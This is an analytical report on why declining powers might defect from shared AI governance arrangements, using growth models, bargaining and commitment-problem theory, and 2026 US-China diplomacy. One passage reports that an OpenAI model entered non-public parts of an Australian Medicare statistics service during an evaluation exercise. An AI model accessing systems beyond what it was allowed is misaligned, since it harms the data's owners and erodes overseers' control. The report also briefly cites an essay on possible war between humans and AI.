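# Why declining powers might defect from shared AI governance arrangements

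## What it means for a falling power to defect from shared AI governance

A shared AI governance arrangement is an agreement by which several states accept binding rules on how they develop artificial intelligence (AI), or jointly run AI systems or institutions. Governments have good reason to want one, because a system built by one country's companies can do damage in another, and a government that restrains only its own companies fears falling behind. But AI may also make some economies grow much faster than others, which would make a lasting agreement harder to maintain. A state could join as one of the strongest members and, ten years later, hold a much smaller share of world output while still bound by the same terms.

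A falling power might defect by leaving the arrangement, cheating, obstructing its work, setting up a competitor or sabotaging it. It might also cling to the arrangement, since weak states often need rules more than strong ones do. Governments' worry about their rank already affects what they will sign. In September 2026 the United States and China were both seeking a decisive advantage in AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and US President Donald Trump had argued that tighter regulation could let China eclipse America.

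### Relative decline

Relative decline is a fall in a state's share of total power or output, which can happen without the state getting any poorer. The annual growth rate of a state's share of world output is roughly the state's growth rate minus the world's. A hypothetical state with 30% of world output that grows at 3% a year while everyone else grows at 4% still has about 28% after ten years. If everyone else grows at 10%, its share falls to about 18% over the decade, although its own economy is a third larger than before.

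A state's decline may be under way or only expected. A state that has already lost much of its share of power has also lost some of its means to pay, punish or coerce others, while one that only expects to decline still has those means and a reason to use them before they shrink. AI probably makes expected decline the more important case, because a lead in AI appears in laboratories well before it appears in national accounts. Such expectations can be wrong, so a government might abandon a treaty over a decline that never comes.

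What scholars measure also differs from what leaders believe. Besides output, scholars usually measure a state's power by its CINC score, which averages its shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The score does not directly count chips, data centres or AI models. A state could fall far behind in AI and keep its CINC score until the gap affected, say, its energy use or defence budget.

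Leaders act on their own reading of events, which can be mixed. "We are leading China, and all others," Trump wrote in September, as ABC News reported. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, guessed that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. In the same interview, reported by Reuters and carried by AsiaOne in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government can believe that it is ahead and still make policy out of fear of falling behind. A test of whether decline leads to defection would therefore not capture, if it measured decline by CINC, a leader who quits over a decline that is so far only forecast.

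Two theories of international relations link a leading state's decline to how states behave. Power-transition theory holds that great wars become more likely as a dissatisfied rising state approaches the leading state's power, and that the danger is greatest near parity, when the leader can still act to stop the challenger. Hegemonic stability theory holds that open international regimes depend on one dominant state, the hegemon, that is able and willing to uphold them. As the hegemon declines, it has less to spend on upholding the rules and gets a smaller share of the benefit, so the regime may decay even if no state attacks the regime.

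### Two kinds of arrangement, five ways to defect

What counts as defection depends largely on the kind of arrangement the state has joined. A rule treaty, such as a proposed cap on AI development, regulates what each member does with its own AI. In a jointly owned AI project, the members fund, own and vote on one AI system or developer. An example is a proposed shared effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at nearly all economically useful mental work.

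Defection can take five forms, and each looks somewhat different in the two settings.

| Form | Example under a rule treaty | Example in a jointly owned AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Open withdrawal | A member gives notice and trains a model above the agreed limit. | A member gives up its stake and restarts a national programme. |
| Secret violation | A member trains a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre. | A member copies the trained model for its own use. |
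| Obstruction from within | A member delays inspectors' visas and blocks the budget. | A member votes down new training runs until it gets a larger share. |
| Building a rival body | A member founds a second organisation with looser standards. | A member pools its chips with other unhappy owners in a competing developer. |
| Sabotage | A member plants malware in a competitor's declared data centres. | A member damages the project's own chips or power supply. |

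Defection can be lawful, since many treaties allow withdrawal and a state that gives proper notice breaks no promise. Withdrawal still counts as defection because the arrangement loses a member and the other members lose whatever benefit they got from its restraint. A state that never joined has not defected, and neither has a member that openly asks for better terms, though the distinction is harder to make if it blocks ordinary business until it gets them.

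The five forms of defection also differ in how easy they are to detect. Withdrawals are public and dated, but cheating is recorded only when someone discovers it, and obstruction can look like honest disagreement. Any historical count will therefore overstate withdrawals relative to the other forms. Motive is also hard to establish, because rising states leave agreements too, and a declining state may leave because of an election or a dispute over money. Attributing defection to decline requires evidence that declining states defect more often than otherwise similar states whose power is stable.

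Under a rule treaty, each member keeps its own laboratories, engineers and computing power, and regains the freedom to use them if it leaves. Its outside option (what it can expect if it leaves or if no agreement holds) is therefore roughly what it could build alone, minus any losses from how the others respond. Those losses may be large, because the other members will probably stop restraining themselves once a major member leaves, and a falling state may suffer most from an open race.

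Whether the falling power wants to leave therefore depends on whether the treaty covers the source of the rising power's growth. If that growth comes from ever larger training runs and the treaty caps them, the cap protects the falling power's position, and the rising power has a motive to leave. If the growth comes from using existing models across the economy, which the treaty doesn't restrict, the falling power keeps losing ground while limiting its own training, and a secret training programme starts to look attractive. These opposite incentives could arise even if the two states' growth rates were the same in both cases.

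Leaving a jointly owned project can be hard because the member may have let its own programme decline. If it leaves, it loses access to the trained model and to any data centres on other members' soil. It also has more to lose as the joint system pulls further ahead of anything it could build alone, so open withdrawal is easier early on. Later, a dissatisfied owner would more plausibly use its votes or try to take a copy of the model with it. But joint ownership, unlike a treaty that only sets limits, lets a state whose economy falls behind collect part of the proceeds from the system that overtook it. This gives the state a reason to stay for as long as it trusts the other owners to keep paying.

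### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China have agreed mostly to talk. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on September 23–25, 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Officials had already held a first session in September, during the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This is why *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called the November meeting the "next round".

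The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, while Beijing calls it an AI dialogue. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, reported "no specific new AI developments" from the summit, according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

The incident channel is the more concrete half of the September deal, but it lacks most of what would make it a rule. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that public statements leave open who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident and what either side should do after a warning. It also reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation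 exercise. Nothing agreed in public establishes whether a similar event on an American or Chinese network would require one government to notify the other. A state cannot secretly violate a duty to report if nobody has defined what it must report.

Chinese participants know about the gap. After the summit, 玉渊谭天, a social media account belonging to China's state broadcaster, set out work for the November session in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a common definition of major risk, the scope and deadlines for reporting incidents, and what should happen when a side fails to report. The last item would attach a consequence to defection for the first time. Bessent's list for the dialogue only partly overlapped with this one. He expected the two countries to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*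 (2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. On November 17 the governments had still not announced a date, EconoTimes reported. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and five days later a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next session as due that month. Neither government is known to have published a result from a separate November session. The Caixin commentary, by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would be a real subject for a rule treaty.

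At their Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed, in Bessent's words, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the Trump administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). Bessent gave this account in a CNBC interview after he got home, which AsiaOne carried. At one point he said humans should be involved in "any" military decision, and at another he applied the limit only to "major" military operations. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) also reported an agreement on AI safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator and it is not known what the "minimum guardrails" are.

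As far as the public record shows, none of this legally binds either government, and a secret breach of the weapons understanding would be very hard to prove. Leaving would forfeit early warnings from the other side and might disrupt the deals made alongside the AI talks. The September package, as Wu described it, included a two-month extension of the trade truce and continued work on cutting tariffs on roughly $30 billion worth of goods, so a government that left the AI dialogue would put those at risk too. Competing hard, by contrast, seems to carry no penalty. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres, and the leaders met anyway. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute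 over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

Some analysts take a kinder view of such thin agreements. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement "may be near impossible" but was also unnecessary for the moment, because the two leaders needed only to create political space by admitting that AI endangers both countries. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the working groups and crisis contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". A country that walked away today would lose little, but if Sacks and Wang are right, it may lose more as officials come to rely on the contacts.

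The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has a more formal basis, an agreement that representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). China proposed the organisation, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Its broad aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and equitable". If the agreement needs ratification, as the founding treaties of international organisations usually do, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states that have only signed it to avoid defeating its object and purpose. They take on the treaty's own duties only when they ratify it. Even then, a member could hardly breach aims this general. A member that left would lose its seat and any training, models or computing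 power the organisation ends up sharing. China's Foreign Ministry has presented the organisation as a way to narrow the AI divide, which would give poorer members that are falling behind a reason to stay.

Four months later the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a one-sentence account in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which drew on the Financial Times. The stated purpose is to protect the members' own supplies, and the agreement places no known limit on anyone's AI. A country that left could lose preferred access to chips or chipmaking equipment if the partners give one another such access, but the reported purpose does not make clear whether they do.

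Britain's Manchester Compact is only a proposal, so no country can defect from it yet. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Disclosure and independent checks could become obligations if governments write them that way.

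A dissatisfied state has little need for the more dramatic forms of defection because it has so many forums to choose from. China already works through several. In September, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He answered that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Shanghai organisation is a third venue. A government that dislikes the direction of one body can put its effort into another without resigning from anything, so observers would struggle to say when it defected.

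None of these arrangements is a jointly owned AI project, and none is known to limit what a member may build. The Shenzhen understanding is the closest to a rule, but it has no published text or means of verification. Evidence about how falling powers treat binding agreements therefore has to come from older fields such as naval limitation, nuclear arms control and trade, where states made specific commitments that they could break.

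## How AI-driven growth could change the ranking of states

AI could change the ranking of states by making some economies grow faster than others. This could happen because some countries put AI to use sooner, or because growth comes to depend on how large an economy already is. An AI boom that raised growth equally everywhere would leave each state's share of world output unchanged. If two economies both grow at a rate g, their outputs after t years are Y₁e^(gt) and Y₂e^(gt), and the ratio stays at Y₁/Y₂ whether g is 2% or 20%.

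### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson worked through the idea that larger economies might grow faster in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay whose conclusions he holds lightly. Today an economy can't quickly turn its output into more workers. Once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, it can: output pays for more machines, the machines do more work, and the extra output pays for more machines still. Growth then accelerates. Davidson represents this with the equation

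Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment works out as k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Take two economies that start with outputs of 30 and 20, and set k at 0.001.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Annual growth rates | Smaller economy's share of the total |
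|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 3% and 2% | 40% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.25 | 7.5% and 3.3% | 31% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 | 30% and 5% | 14% |

After 30 years the smaller economy is growing faster than ever, yet it has lost almost two-thirds of its share. The equation breaks down in year 34, when the larger economy's output becomes infinite. Limits on energy and materials would slow actual growth long before that, so the equation can describe only the period when growth is still speeding up. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

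### Trade, foreign inputs and copying

The two economies in the example do not trade. If they did, each would grow partly on the other's output, so their growth would depend on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If every other country had the same AI and traded with one another, their bloc would produce 75% and outgrow the United States. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with its partners, to outgrow the rest of the world.

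Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share from 25% to about 70%. (Eight times 25% is 200%, so he must be multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. The 25% figure uses market exchange rates, however. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy is already larger than America's, and it is not obvious which measure matters more for building robots and power stations.

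A leader would also depend on foreign suppliers. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, has learned over decades. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share and still increase its lead. If its output were doubling every year, it would soon recover the loss. It could also decouple gradually, or use the threat of ending trade to get terms that protect its lead.

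The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* argues nearly the opposite, that no country can win economically from AI on its own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of its type of chipmaking machine, Japan produces roughly 90% of two materials essential to chipmaking, and China dominates the processing of rare earths. The two views may apply at different times. Suppliers have strong leverage over the leading state now, but that leverage would weaken if advanced AI made their products easier to copy. In that case, Japan and the Netherlands would do better to ask early for a guaranteed place in any shared AI arrangement.

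Davidson finds most convincing the objection that other countries can copy the leader. Countries behind the frontier can imitate discoveries that the leading country had to make itself, which is partly how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. AI seems easy to imitate. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques, and OpenAI helped others reproduce its o1 model just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. Rivals can also train on a model's answers, hack its developer or take apart a robot they have bought.

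The leading state's own companies would also spread the technology. AI can supply mental work, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, German workers follow instructions from American AI systems to build better robots in existing German factories. If several American companies compete for that business, the Germans may keep most of the gains, and the robots used to build more robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid profitable sales, which would lower American output to raise the American share of world output.

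Davidson concludes that a leading country, whether the United States or China, could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He is unsure whether anyone will make that effort. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power and used obedient AI to run the government might also do it.

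Allies who joined such a bloc would worry about being shut out later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners can shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson suggests that a shared ideology or some credible promise might hold the bloc together, but Japan or France could reasonably fear that the United States would turn the same controls on them. His essay leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop a leading country.

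The need to withhold technology deliberately matters for shared governance because a state that falls behind as a result knows which government to blame. It will probably judge any agreement with that government by how much access to the technology it provides.

### Slower forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30 points, in a model by the research group Epoch AI. Ege Erdil, the Epoch model's lead author, does not expect America to average 30% growth over the next ten years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of about 18% a year in a scenario where AI automates all work within 20 years. Most of the other estimates are below 3 points.

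Only a few of these forecasts compare countries. OECD economists expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology sectors and are adopting AI faster. They expect gains up to 50% smaller in several other G7 economies. For Europe as a whole, the International Monetary Fund expects AI to raise productivity by about 1% in total over five years, with Luxembourg gaining more than four times as much as Romania.

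These differences would barely change the ranking of states. At the top of the OECD's range, America would grow about 0.65 percentage points a year faster than a slow adopter, which would make its economy about 7% larger relative to the other after a decade. Europe's relative decline has been faster than that, even without AI. The EU's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a loss of about 1.5% of its share each year.

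The council, which advises the US president, named its paper after the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and asked whether AI would cause a second divergence. It listed other people's estimates of how much AI will raise output, which range from about 1% to more than 45%, but did not forecast AI growth country by country and left AGI largely out of scope. Its own projections are about President Trump's policies. It expects deregulation, for instance, to add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual American growth for two decades. A government is likely to overestimate the benefits of its own programme, but the claimed effect is similar in size to what the OECD economists expect from AI.

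The council mostly measured investment, performance and use, and on most of these measures it ranked the United States first, China second and the EU third. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9 billion, though China's public spending on AI was an estimated $56 billion in 2025. High spending shows which states are trying hardest to lead, but it may not lead to growth.

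AI-driven growth might not change the ranking of states quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving fast, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that in safety-critical fields the use of AI trails its invention by decades.

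If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions will adopt AI slowly, a leader's growth will stay moderate, and followers will have time to adapt. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so followers would have much the same tools. But the ranking could still change, because some countries reform faster than others, and those that gain most may not be the ones with the best laboratories. The United States ranked twenty-fourth in the share of people using generative AI in late 2025, behind countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, according to Microsoft figures that the Council on Foreign Relations cites. Danish businesses adopt AI at eight times the rate of Romanian ones.

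### How far followers trail

Followers are months behind on the models themselves. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the strongest open-weight model (one whose trained weights anyone can download) on December 3, 2026 was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, found that China's GLM-5.3 matched the level closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier.

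These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they measure the gap between countries only indirectly. Because the best open model is Chinese, China's best public model is at most 93 days behind on Raschka's measure. Laboratories in either country may have better unreleased models.

A lag of three months matters little unless growth is extremely fast. If two otherwise equal economies follow the same path three months apart, the later one is less than 1% smaller when both grow at 3% a year, and about 4% smaller at 18%. A ten-year delay in deploying AI across the economy would leave the later one about a quarter smaller at 3% growth and about 80% smaller at 18%.

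Compute, meaning the computing power used to train and run AI systems, may determine which of these delays a country suffers. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A Chinese company can therefore have a model nearly as good as an American one but far fewer chips to run it on. The amount of compute added worldwide doubles every nine months, so a country has to double its own additions just as often to keep its share of new compute.

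### Who would fall

In the first scenario, American companies keep their lead, and Washington and its allies withhold the best chips and models from everyone else. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar, could grow into a bloc that does this. China would lose most, since it is the only other contender and the main target of the controls. Russia would also fall in the ranking. Only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200 in late 2025, and Russia was not one of them, according to Microsoft figures in the Council of Economic Advisers' report.

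Japan and the EU would have access to American AI, so they could gain on China while losing ground to the United States. How much they lost would depend on what they could charge for their machines and materials. If the United States reached 70% of world output, the combined share of all other countries would drop from 75% to 30%. A country whose share fell in proportion would lose three-fifths of it.

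A Chinese lead would more likely come from industrial scale. Davidson thinks China could pass half of world output if building superintelligence takes a massive industrial effort. China already generates twice as much electricity as the United States, and Chinese organisations employ about 37% of the top AI researchers, compared with 32% for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Its main shortage is advanced chips. If China took the lead, the United States would be the most important declining power, having fallen from first place. The EU and Japan would probably decline too, because they sell cars and machinery that an automated Chinese industry would make more cheaply. Russia might do better as a supplier of energy and a user of Chinese models, but it would become more dependent on Beijing.

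If AI spread widely, it would raise output most in countries with many factories and workers for it to direct. China and India would gain share of world production and the United States would lose share, even if American companies had invented most of the technology. American shareholders might still collect much of the profit, so the country's share of world income could fall less than its share of production. Japan and the Netherlands would lose leverage as other countries learned to make the same products. The poorest countries might not benefit much, since low-income economies accounted for less than 1% of generative AI use in 2024.

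If AI changes economies slowly, pre-AI trends would mostly continue. The EU would keep falling, and Japan probably would too if it is among the G7 countries with small expected gains. China's path is less certain. It needs to grow by nearly 4.2% a year until 2035 to meet its target of doubling income per head, and its workforce is shrinking, so it could stop gaining on the United States if AI disappoints. AI would do little to change Russia's position.

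The EU therefore loses share in three of the four cases, and under wide diffusion it gains only if its factories adopt AI about as fast as China's. The United States loses share in two cases, which complicates any AI treaty because the country whose participation matters most cannot be sure of keeping its top rank.

The scenarios differ even more in how fast the shift would happen than in which states would lose ground. The table assumes constant growth rates and starts the United States at a quarter of world output and China at a sixth. The 18% growth rate comes from Korinek and Suh's scenario, and the 12% for China is the world growth rate in Epoch's model when AI has automated 40% of tasks. The rates for wide diffusion are only illustrative.

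| Scenario | Assumed annual growth | Whose share falls | Years until it halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lead | United States 18%, others 3% | All other countries together | 12 |
| Chinese lead | China 12%, others 3% | All other countries together | 23 |
| Wide diffusion | United States 10%, others 12% | United States | 47 |
| Slow change | Slow adopter 0.65 points below the rest | A slow adopter, from AI alone | More than 100 |

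The EU's share fell by almost half over 45 years, so if AI spread widely, the United States' share would fall at a pace governments have already experienced. If the United States led instead, the rest of the world's share would fall almost four times as fast. The United States would outgrow everyone else by 15 percentage points a year, whereas Britain would have done so by only about 2 points a year even if its eightfold rise had taken just a century. Agreements are harder to keep when members expect power to shift that quickly.

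Accelerating growth would also make the shift hard to see at first. In the example with Davidson's equation, the smaller economy loses 9 percentage points of its share in the first twenty years and nearly 17 points in the next ten years.

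## When falling power makes a bargain collapse

A state that expects to decline should still be able to find a deal it prefers to war. War destroys some of what both sides want, so settling on roughly the terms that fighting would have produced would leave them more to share. In an overview of this bargaining theory of war, Lake and Wan (2025) explain that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

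Suppose two states share benefits worth 1 a year, and the state that is about to decline has a 60% chance of winning a war. The winner would take all the benefits, but the war would permanently destroy a fifth of them. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year to the declining state and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to its rival. Any split that gives the declining state between 0.48 and 0.68 is better for both than war. If the odds never changed, the two states could agree on one such split and keep to it.

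When one state is rising, the odds of winning a war change over time. This creates a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later gain the power and the motive to break it. The rising state can promise to be generous in ten years, but no higher authority will make it keep its word. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed that this can lead to war even if both sides agree on the odds, understand each other's motives and want to avoid the costs of fighting. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. He gives the war over Kuwait as an example, since an Iraq that controlled the region's oil could have put pressure on the United States without invading it.

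The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no reason to fight now.

### The condition for breakdown

Let p be the declining state's chance of winning now and q its chance from next year onwards. War destroys a share d of the benefits. The discount factor δ measures patience. If δ is 0.9, a benefit that arrives next year counts for 90% of the same benefit today.

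If the declining state fights now, it can expect p(1 − d) a year for good, which is worth

p(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

If it waits, the most it can get this year is everything, or 1. From next year the rising state will offer only enough to make war not worth starting, which is q(1 − d) a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δq(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

The declining state fights if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition under which no deal holds:

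(1 − d)(p − δq) > 1 − δ

Fearon treated war as causing a single loss. The version here instead follows Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), in which war destroys a share of all future benefits. Powell's earlier book, *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), also models bargaining under shifting power.

With δ = 0.9, d = 0.2 and p = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.1. If the declining state's chance of winning drops to 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.27) = 0.264, and the deal collapses. If it drops only to 0.55, the left-hand side is 0.084 and the deal holds. The deal collapses if the chance drops below about 0.53.

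Dividing the left-hand side by 1 − δ gives the share of this year's benefits that would persuade the declining state to wait. For a drop to 0.55, that share is 84%, which the rising state can give. It rises to 264% for a drop to 0.3, which is impossible because the rising state can't give more than 100% of the benefits.

A slow decline is much easier to compensate for than a fast one. If the chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in ten yearly steps of three points, the declining state will accept about 70% of the benefits in the first year and gradually less after that. The deal holds throughout, although the total decline is the same as in the case that led to war. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested a two-stage version of this bargaining in an experiment. In each stage, the rising side made an offer and the declining side accepted or fought, and the odds shifted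 between the stages. There were fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller. People in an experiment risk far less than governments do, but the result is in the direction the theory predicts.

Whether the deal survives also depends on how much war would destroy. With the same steep drop to 0.3, the deal would survive if war destroyed more than about 70% of future benefits. A war between nuclear powers could plausibly destroy that much, as could one that ruined the few factories able to make advanced chips. Sabotage of a single data centre would destroy much less, so it could tempt a state that would never start a war.

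### Who keeps the savings from peace

The condition above assumes that the rising state makes all the later offers and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell lets the declining state make the offers instead. After a drop to 0.3, the rising state could get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year by fighting, so it will accept 0.56 and leave its rival 0.44. Under Fearon's assumption the declining state would get only 0.24. The condition for breakdown becomes

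(1 − d)(p + δ(1 − q)) > 1

With the same numbers the left-hand side is 0.984, so the deal narrowly survives.

| Declining state's chance of winning next year | Share it needs this year if the rising state keeps the savings | Share it needs this year if the declining state keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 84% | None |
| 0.3 | 264% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 336% | 156% |

A deal is possible when the required share is 100% or less. Guaranteeing the declining state part of the later savings can therefore keep a bargain from collapsing, unless the decline is too steep.

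Patience makes this problem worse, because a patient government cares more about the years of poor terms after its decline and so has more reason to act while it is strong. If the rising state keeps the savings, a government with δ = 0.9 fights when its military odds are set to fall by about seven points in a year, and one with δ = 0.97 fights over a fall of just two. In the American-lead scenario from the previous section, the combined share of world output held by all other countries falls by about three points a year. If military odds moved at the same pace, only the less patient government would keep the deal.

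However, a country's odds of winning a war can change without a matching change in its economic output, and a sudden jump in those odds would be more dangerous than steady growth. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI systems sometimes improve abruptly as developers add data and computing power, and that AI may speed up its own development. He is writing about a war between humans and AI systems, but the point also applies to states to the extent that their armed forces depend on AI. A new model that could find an enemy's missile submarines might change the odds between two countries in months, long before it changed either country's share of world output.

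### From war to treaties

Powell applies the same reasoning to coups, civil wars and other damaging actions that lock in a share of future benefits before the odds shift. An owner of a joint AI project could similarly take a copy of the trained model while it still has access. This would damage the project, but the owner would keep a capability that the others could no longer vote to take away.

Unlike war, leaving a rule treaty usually doesn't lock in the current balance of power, so the rival keeps growing and the state that left keeps declining. A member considering leaving or cheating therefore has to compare staying in the treaty with being outside it, year after year. A repeated game represents that choice better than a single decision to fight.

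Suppose a member gets 3 a year while everyone complies. If it cheats, it gets 5 for one year. The others then find out, the treaty collapses, and it gets 1 a year from then on. Cheating gains it 2 at once and costs it 2 in every later year. If G is the immediate gain and g is the yearly gap between compliance and breakdown, the member complies when

gδ / (1 − δ) ≥ G, or equivalently δ ≥ G / (G + g)

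Here both G and g are 2, so the member complies if δ is at least 0.5.

Now suppose the member is declining, and compliance will yield only 1.5 from next year. If breakdown still yields 1, the gap shrinks to 0.5 and the member needs a δ of at least 0.8 to keep complying. But decline may also hurt the member outside the treaty. If breakdown will yield −0.5, the gap is 2 again and the threshold returns to 0.5.

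| Member's prospects | Compliance pays later | Breakdown pays later | Yearly gap | Lowest δ if the others detect cheating after one year | Lowest δ if detection takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decline | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Decline inside the treaty only | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Decline inside and outside | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

A member that has lost half its benefits from the treaty can be as reliable as one that has lost nothing, as long as leaving would hurt it just as much. Decline affects a member's reliability only if it changes the gap between what the member gets by staying and what it would get by leaving. To predict defection, an observer would need to estimate how the state would fare outside the treaty, which is much harder than measuring its share of world output.

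The table assumes that cheating always gains the member 2. If cheating still yielded 5 after the value of complying had fallen to 1.5, the gain would be 3.5, and a member that declined only inside the treaty would need a δ of 0.875. The threshold is lower for open withdrawal, because a state that gives notice gets no head start if the others respond at once. It therefore stays as long as it is even slightly better off inside, unless it is threatening to leave as a bargaining tactic.

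Patience helps sustain a treaty, because cheating brings a short gain followed by lasting losses. In the war model, patience makes the declining state more willing to fight, because the gain from war is permanent. The treaty result therefore depends on the victim still being able to retaliate. Fearon compares states that could gain a great deal by striking first to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace but cannot trust the other not to shoot them in the back. Repetition does not help them, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate in the next round. AI treaties would have the same problem if a year of secret training could give a cheat a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else.

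A treaty can also fail without any shift in power if guarding against violations costs too much. In another of Powell's models, a state may prefer to fight when deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. The members of an AI treaty would have to pay for inspectors, intelligence work and perhaps spare computing power in case the treaty collapsed, which would make compliance less worthwhile.

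### Freezing, permitting or offsetting the decline

If a power shift threatens the bargain, the two sides could bargain over the shift itself. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) adds this possibility to the standard model. Two states divide a territory and also a separate stock of resources that determines who would win a war. In this model, war never happens, however large or fast the expected shift, because the rising state can give up some of its future strength today and has good reason to do so if the alternative is an attack.

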